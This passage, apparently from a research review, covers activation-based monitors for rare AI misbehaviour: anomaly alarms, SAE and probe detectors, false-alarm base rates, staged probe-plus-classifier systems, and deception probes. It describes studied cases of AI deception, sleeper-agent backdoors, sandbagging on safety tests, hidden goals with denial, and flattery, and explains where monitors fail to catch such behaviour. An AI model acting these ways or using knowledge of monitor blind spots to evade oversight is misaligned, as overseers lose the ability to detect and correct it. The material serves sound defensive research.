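An activation's distance from the mean adds up the chance variation in thousands of numbers. Suppose again that harmless activations have 4,096 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1. Their squared distance from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of 91. A behaviour that shifts activations by 10 adds only 100 to this average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78 even with unlimited normal data. A difference vector from a single labelled positive reached 0.86 in the same setting.

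If the alarm used only 200 of the numbers, and those contained the whole shift, its AUROC would be about 0.998. But nobody can know which 200 to use for an unseen behaviour. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) use the normal data to choose which numbers to use. They observe that similar harmless texts tend to activate the same small set of SAE latents, and they build a detector from this in four steps.

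1. Encode harmless activations with an SAE and sort them into 50 to 200 clusters.
2. Keep only the latents that are active most often across all the harmless data.
3. Assign each new activation to the nearest cluster.
4. Add up the absolute differences between its remaining latents and the cluster's averages.

Another version fits small adjustments to the SAE for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the alarm, much like Q. The researchers trained these detectors only on the harmless part of their data, then tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful text and adversarial attacks. The table gives averages for the five larger of their six models.

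| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with unsafe labels | 0.986 | 94% |
| SAE reconstruction error, adjusted by cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance between latents and cluster averages | 0.904 | 47% |
| Mixture of bell-shaped clusters, raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.893 | 48% |

An alarm built without any unsafe examples can evidently catch about half of them, but the SAE contributed little beyond what simpler methods found in the raw activations. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it had labels for the kinds of harm in the test. But the alarm benefited from harmless data that included the safe parts of the test benchmarks, and even the models' refusals of the same kinds of attack. A real monitor would seldom have normal data that match its problem so closely.

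### Harmless text that looks strange

Chen and colleagues then tried two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the training data: everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help. At the same threshold that had flagged 5% of familiar harmless text, the detector based on cluster averages flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the model.

They corrected this by labelling 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones (roughly 3,000 and 500 examples). For each cluster, they replaced the score s with a·s + b, choosing a and b to fit the labels. This worked because the two kinds of text were concentrated in different clusters. Between two and nine clusters held half of the unsafe examples, and one to three others held half of the new harmless text. False alarms on the new text fell to 4.1% or less for both SAE detectors, and their AUROC rose to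 between 0.96 and 0.99. The detector based on reconstruction error slightly outperformed the supervised probe on all six models.

The two detectors had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.89 with only about ten labels of each kind. The corrected detector is partly supervised, because it has learned from labels which clusters are dangerous. The labels came from the same two sources of harmless text as the test, so the result doesn't show how the detector would react to a third source. Chen and colleagues say they don't recommend these methods as a replacement for supervised ones. They warn that operators who get too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more unsafe text.

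Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine reconstruction error with a measure of how surprising the active latents are:

F = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error in training, fᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is how often that latent was active in training. A latent that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active one time in 1,000 adds 6.9 times its strength.

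The score was tested on a small model trained only on simple, correctly spelled stories. A threshold two standard deviations above the training average flagged 99.8% of texts with a typo in four out of five words, but only 2.3% of clean texts. Shakespeare also scored higher than the stories on average. The score is therefore good at recognising text unlike the training data, but such text can be harmless, as it was in both of these cases.

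In the same study, successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B activated more latents than failed ones, but a detector based on the number of extra latents was only 67.8% accurate. Always guessing failure would have been 54% accurate. This task is harder than separating attacks from harmless prompts, because both groups were attacks.

An alarm for attacks in general can perform much better. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares each prompt with a fixed set of harmless ones and records how its nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. A detector trained only on harmless prompts had an average AUROC of 0.94 across ten kinds of attack on Llama2-7B, and the score varied little between them.

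Such results may still overstate how well an alarm would handle an unforeseen failure. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that existing models have trained on so much safety data that failures new to them are hard to find. Their benchmark gives monitors a restricted training set and tests them on seven sets of failures outside it.

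### Answers produced for unusual reasons

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". A harmless question about an unfamiliar subject is an unusual input, but the model may still answer it for the usual reasons.

Much of the evidence comes from the "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). These models were trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The alarm is trained only on Alice's easy questions and then has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, which are also new to it. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

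Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were responding only to the absence of the name Alice, so they used 16 names for each character and tested on held-out names. This made the anomalies harder to detect on most tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over tasks.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
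|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Number of latents never active on trusted examples | not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | not reported |
| Directions with extra variance in the test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The SAE again added almost nothing. Across tasks and layers, the latent-counting detector's scores correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance scores. The misconception probe learned from labels to separate false beliefs from true statements, but this distinction predicted Bob's errors poorly.

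The detector in the last row uses the trusted examples to rescale the activations, then looks for directions in which a batch of unlabelled test data varies more than expected. This avoids the problem with rescaling by data that already contain the behaviour. However, Bob's answers were not rare in the test data, and the advantage would probably disappear for a one-in-a-million behaviour, which adds very little variance.

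Average performance varied widely between tasks. The detectors for Llama averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic. They averaged 0.49 on estimating city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on both of these tasks. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, from the research group behind the study, concludes that models can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group gave the work a lower priority as a result.

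Detection mostly depended on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were, compared with their total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the squared distance between the two means was less than 1% of that variance. A labelled probe could still succeed in such a case. If the activations have 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, 1% corresponds to a shift of 6.4 times the standard deviation of one dimension. A detector that measures distance from the mean would then have an AUROC of about 0.62, while the best possible probe would make almost no mistakes, because it can ignore every direction except that of the shift.

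### When unusual and dangerous come apart

The main objection to these alarms is that unusual activity is seldom dangerous, and that they can miss dangerous activity that looks normal. The false alarms on new harmless text support the first point. A chemical plant may make the same product for months, but users of a general chatbot bring it new subjects, languages and writing styles every day.

The Llama results support the second half, and a behaviour can also become part of what counts as normal. Suppose a share p of the reference data already shows a behaviour that shifts activations by s along one direction, where the noise has a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical case along that direction is then

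(1 − p)²s² / (1 + p(1 − p)s²)

The 99% limit for a single direction is 6.6. With s = 10, the distance changes as follows.

| Share of the reference data that shows the behaviour | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 49 |
| 1 in 10 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 5 | 3.8 |

A few undetected cases in the reference data do little harm. But if a model already flatters its users in a fifth of its conversations, an alarm fitted to those conversations will treat flattery as normal. It could still detect a change after later training if the reference data come from before the change.

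One reply to the objection is to specify more narrowly what has to be unusual. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) train a module to separate the goal of a request from its framing, using prompts that vary each in a controlled way. They apply the alarm only to the framing, because attackers often hide a malicious goal behind an elaborate pretext. This should reduce false alarms caused by unfamiliar subjects, but the alarm will miss attacks that don't depend on framing. Like the specialised dictionaries, this method requires some idea of what to look for.

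Checking a model for departures from its normal activity is more like process monitoring when the model has a narrow use. If a model only sorts insurance claims, most of its activity should be repetitive, and sudden activity related to its own access permissions would stand out. The same activity would be normal in a model that manages computer systems.

An alarm can flag cases for a person or a stronger model to examine, without having to determine whether they are dangerous, if the reviewer can handle the number of false alarms.

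## False alarms and the design of a monitor for rare behaviour

The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends on the behaviour's base rate as well as the detector. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 shows a dangerous behaviour, and a detector has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Among 10 million conversations, 100 show the behaviour, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which adds about 100,000 false alarms, or about 1,100 for each true one.

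For a base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Half the alarms are true when f = πr/(1 − π). In this example, this value of f is 0.0009%, or one false alarm for every 111,000 harmless conversations.

| False-positive rate | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 110 |
| 0.01% | 11 |
| 0.0009% | 1 |

Better recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall would only reduce the number of false alarms per true one from 1,100 to 1,000. The required false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Eleven false alarms for each true one may be acceptable if a person reads every flagged conversation, but not if the system automatically suspends the user's account.

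### Equal AUROC, different detectors

AUROC averages over all thresholds, and most of them are far too lenient for a rare behaviour. The three detectors in this table all have an AUROC of 0.98.

| How the detector ranks cases | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.0009% |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes' scores follow bell curves with the same spread | 72% | 8% |
| 96% of positives score above every harmless case; the rest score like harmless ones | 96% | 96% |
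| Every positive scores above 98% of harmless cases and below the other 2% | 0% | 0% |

The last row could describe a deception probe that gives its highest scores to harmless discussions of lying.

Real probes also lose recall quickly as the threshold rises. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents from one model's activations as it processed another model's transcripts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

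Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a larger gap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting which attacks would succeed, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 successful attacks.

The detector with the highest AUROC is therefore not always the best choice. In another experiment, Gao trained a probe for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 against 0.934), but it caught more cases (81% against 78%) with fewer false alarms (6.7% against 8.7%). Gao had already seen the test results, so this illustrates the problem but doesn't establish that the training method works better.

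### How much data a threshold needs

An engineer can set the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. By a standard rule that Gao applies to monitors, this gives 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below α if

m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

which is about 3/α when α is small.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
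| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0009% | about 333,000 |

Setting the threshold at the highest harmless score guarantees few false alarms but not good recall, since most of the positives may score below it. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.0009% to within about 20% takes around 25 false alarms, and therefore about 2.8 million harmless conversations.

Ordinary traffic can supply that many conversations, but someone has to check the highest-scoring ones. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 333,000 would contain about three real cases. Treating these as harmless would lead the engineer to set the threshold too high to catch similar cases.

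Measuring recall takes far fewer examples, but they are much harder to find. If a detector catches ten positives out of ten, its true recall could still be as low as 74%. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 positives, and finding that many would take about 14 million conversations.

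Several scores from the same task don't count as independent cases. In a test of agents that use a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent kinds of harmless task for setting thresholds. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29 kinds, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

A long task gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-positive rate at each step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Errors at neighbouring steps usually occur together, so the real increase is smaller, but the engineer should still set the threshold using the false-alarm rate measured over whole tasks.

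A threshold can also fail when the data change. On AgentDojo, a threshold meant to limit the false alarm rate to 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on new tasks.

### A cheap probe and a stronger reader

A staged monitor runs a detector that needs little compute on everything and sends suspicious cases to one that needs more, usually a language model that reads the text. Suppose a probe passes on 1% of harmless conversations, the language model wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless ones it receives, and each catches 95% of the real cases that reach it. If their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 0.001% and the recall is 90%. If about one conversation in 100,000 is a real case, almost half the alarms are true. The language model has to process only about 1% of the traffic.

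Assuming that the probe and the reader make errors independently is optimistic, because conversations that mislead the probe are often difficult for the reader too. If the reader wrongly confirms 2% of the probe's false alarms, 22 false alarms remain for each true one. The reader also never sees the cases that the probe misses, so the probe needs a lenient threshold.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for requests that would help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only 3,175 prompts and conversations. Long prompts were the hardest problem, because Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens and averaging a probe's scores over all of them hides a short harmful request. The probe they selected therefore computes a weighted average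 within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Errors | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity prompts flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
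| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language-model classifiers. The staged version classifies prompts with low probe scores as harmless and those with high scores as harmful, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that a staged monitor can do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

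These error rates are still too high for a very rare behaviour. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 90% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts would raise about 780 false alarms for each attack it caught. The test set contained 33,132 ordinary short prompts, so even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could only be shown to have a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 11,000.

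Anthropic has reported a much lower rate on live traffic. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used language models to check both prompts and replies, which increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put a linear probe in front of the language model that does the checking. The system is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

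1. The probe reads activations from the monitored model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it produces each token.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The complete system used about a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier run on every exchange. For a model of moderate size, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

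Adding the probe to a classifier also improves accuracy. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the pair worked better than two classifiers combined, because the probe's scores were less closely related to either classifier's scores than those were to each other. Still, a flag rate of 0.05% means 50 flags per 100,000 exchanges. If only one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at most one flag in 50 would be correct.

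A probe can detect more harmful activity than a language model does. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at the AI developer Reflection AI that carries information forward from token to token. They trained it on about a million labelled pieces of agent transcripts. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new transcripts, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. At a threshold meant to flag 1%, the probe caught 65.0% and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

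Kimi K3 did better than the probe in other respects. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.03% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe. It also did better on isolated requests when the false-positive rate had to be below 10%.

The probe needed little arithmetic but still slowed the system slightly. With 64 users at once, it reduced output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own.

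Alfano and colleagues list seven recent probe designs, including ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and all seven learn directly from labels. The main example of an SAE monitor in use is still the personal-data detector at Rakuten. It reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small separate model that processes the same messages as the main one. Goodfire calculated that the detector costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as language models with comparable accuracy. When the developers asked Llama 3.1 8B itself to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe. The saving comes from reading a small model's activations, so a probe without an SAE would have it too.

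### What a dictionary costs

The comparison in this table assumes activations with 4,096 numbers and an SAE with 131,072 latents.

| | One probe for each behaviour | SAE dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first detector | Collect labels and run the labelled text through the model | Collect billions of activations, train the SAE, then choose latents, usually with labels |
| Each further behaviour | New labels and a new probe | Usually new labels to choose latents |
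| Operations per token | About 8,000 | About 130,000 for 16 latents; 1.1 billion for all of them |
| After a change of model | Run the labelled text again and refit | Repeat every step |

Each latent takes about as much arithmetic as a probe on the same layer, so computing the whole dictionary takes about as much as running 131,072 probes. A company with a hundred behaviours to monitor would still use less compute by running a probe for each.

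The initial cost of a dictionary is falling. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one night. Probes can also be expensive to prepare. Alfano and colleagues' labelled transcripts contained 2.1 billion tokens, not far short of the number of activations Goodfire collected. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they designed a probe that could learn from short prompts and work on long ones.

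When the monitored model changes, a probe is easier to retrain than a dictionary because its labelled text remains useful. If the labels describe requests, an engineer can run the same requests through the new model and fit the probe again. If they describe the model's own behaviour, such as lying, the new model has to produce new examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained a separate lie probe for each of four models, using that model's own replies. A new dictionary also needs new latent descriptions, because its latents may not match those of the old one.

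A monitor that reads a fixed separate model, as Rakuten's does, doesn't need retraining when the main model changes. This works for personal data, which is visible in the text. It is less suitable for detecting a hidden intention in the main model, because the separate model has only the text as evidence.

A dictionary is easiest to justify when researchers use it for audits or for checking training data as well as for detection, because it has seldom reduced the number of labels that a good detector needs.

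### Standing in for missing positives

When researchers have too few real examples of misbehaviour, they have to create substitutes. They can stage situations in which a model misbehaves, or train a model to misbehave. A detector trained on these examples may learn to recognise the staging or the effects of the training instead of the misbehaviour.

The best-known staged approach comes from a 2025 study in which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Bajwa and Poesio describe the design and reuse it on an 8-billion-parameter model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

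1. Write a pair of prompts, one telling the model that it is an honest assistant and the other that it is a deceptive one.
2. Give both the same true statement as the start of a reply, and cut off the last five words so that it could still end truthfully or falsely.
3. Train the probe only on activations from this shared text.

The words are identical in both cases, so the difference in activations should reflect whether the model intends to deceive, but it could also reflect the role the prompt assigned. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore tested the probes in other situations, including one where a trader conceals insider trading and one where a model deliberately does badly on safety tests.

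One study compared logistic probes, difference vectors and SAE probes. Logistic probes were best at separating deceptive replies from conversations unrelated to deception, the test most relevant to false alarms. The methods differed less in separating deceptive replies from honest ones. In Bajwa and Poesio's smaller experiment, logistic probes were again better than difference vectors at detecting deception.

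*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes trained on instructed pairs against ten deception datasets and argues for separate probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. The type of fact in the training statements explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance. One comparison picked the best probe for each test set using that set's own results, so it gives an upper limit on the benefit of specialising.

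False alarms also add up across separate probes. If ten probes each detect a different kind of deception and their false alarms seldom overlap, each needs a false-positive rate of 0.00009% for half of all alarms to be true, assuming the same total base rate and recall.

Models trained to misbehave provide positive examples without a prompt that asks for deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tested simple probes on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives one year and dangerously when it gives another. The probes detected the switch even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. One possible reason is that the model's activations differ so much between the two states that many directions separate them. The backdoor training may have produced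 this difference, so the result may not apply to deception that develops in other ways.

Later studies use more varied models. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour. Each one reasons openly about the behaviour before denying it, which makes the lies easy to label. The researchers excluded another model because it did not lie consistently enough. A model that developed deception by itself might lie less consistently or reason less openly.

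*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes eight models adjusted to have hidden beliefs or goals. One steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. Almost every probe improved with model size, and most had AUROCs above 0.90 on the largest models. These results are strong evidence of a usable signal, but as the earlier examples show, they don't establish that the probes would work at a very low false-positive rate.

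Recall measured on staged examples can overstate recall in deployment. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 92.1% of harmful transcripts from their synthetic attacks but 72.7% of those from real deployment. At the more lenient 5% setting, the figures were 97.8% and 92.5%, so testing only at that setting would have hidden most of the gap.

People can judge cyber misuse from a transcript, but strategic deception is harder to identify because a false statement may be an honest mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has enough examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. They consider the existing substitutes for such examples valuable but insufficient on their own.

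Staged examples of the rare behaviour are less of a problem for measuring false alarms, because an engineer can set the threshold on real, mostly harmless traffic and use the staged examples only to estimate recall. The false-positive rate will then be reliable as long as the traffic doesn't change, but recall on real cases may be lower than estimated.

### Combining the designs

Probes and dictionaries can do different jobs in the same system. The evidence for each step varies.

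| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Probes check all traffic for known behaviours | Used in production at Google |
| A language model reads suspicious cases | Tested on live traffic at Anthropic and on collected prompts at Google |
| SAE latents explain what a probe flagged | Tested on jailbreak benchmarks |
| An alarm for unusual activity sends further cases to the reader | Tested only on benchmarks |
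| Researchers use a dictionary or written descriptions of activations to look for unknown behaviours | Used in audits, with mixed results |
| Confirmed cases become positives for a new probe | Simulated with spam and dishonest answers |

None of these studies went from an unlabelled behaviour all the way to a working probe for it. Training the probe looks feasible, since Tyagi and Heimersheim trained useful probes from ten or fewer positive examples, but finding those first examples is harder.

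Reading conversations at random is too slow a way to find rare behaviour. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, someone who reads 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding a single case. They would find about nine if they read 10,000 conversations flagged by a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With an alarm for unusual activity that catches half the cases at a 5% false-positive rate, they would find about one. Such an alarm is far too inaccurate to block conversations automatically, but reading the conversations it flags turns up about ten times as many cases as reading the same number at random.

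Searching a dictionary by its latents' descriptions could be even more efficient, but it depends on finding latents that respond to the behaviour itself. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents labelled as deception-related failed to flag clear cases of strategic lying. SAE activations did show some clear patterns in a separate insider-trading test, where the researchers compared responses they had already sorted into groups.

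The way a team finds new positives also affects what the next probe learns. If every new example comes from conversations that existing probes flagged, the training data will contain more of what those probes already detect and none of what they miss. The team could reduce this bias by reserving some of the reader's time for conversations that the probes scored as harmless but that an unusual-activity alarm or a dictionary search selected. A team with capacity for 10,000 readings a month could use 8,000 for conversations the probes flagged and 2,000 for these others, then adjust the split according to how many real cases each group contains.
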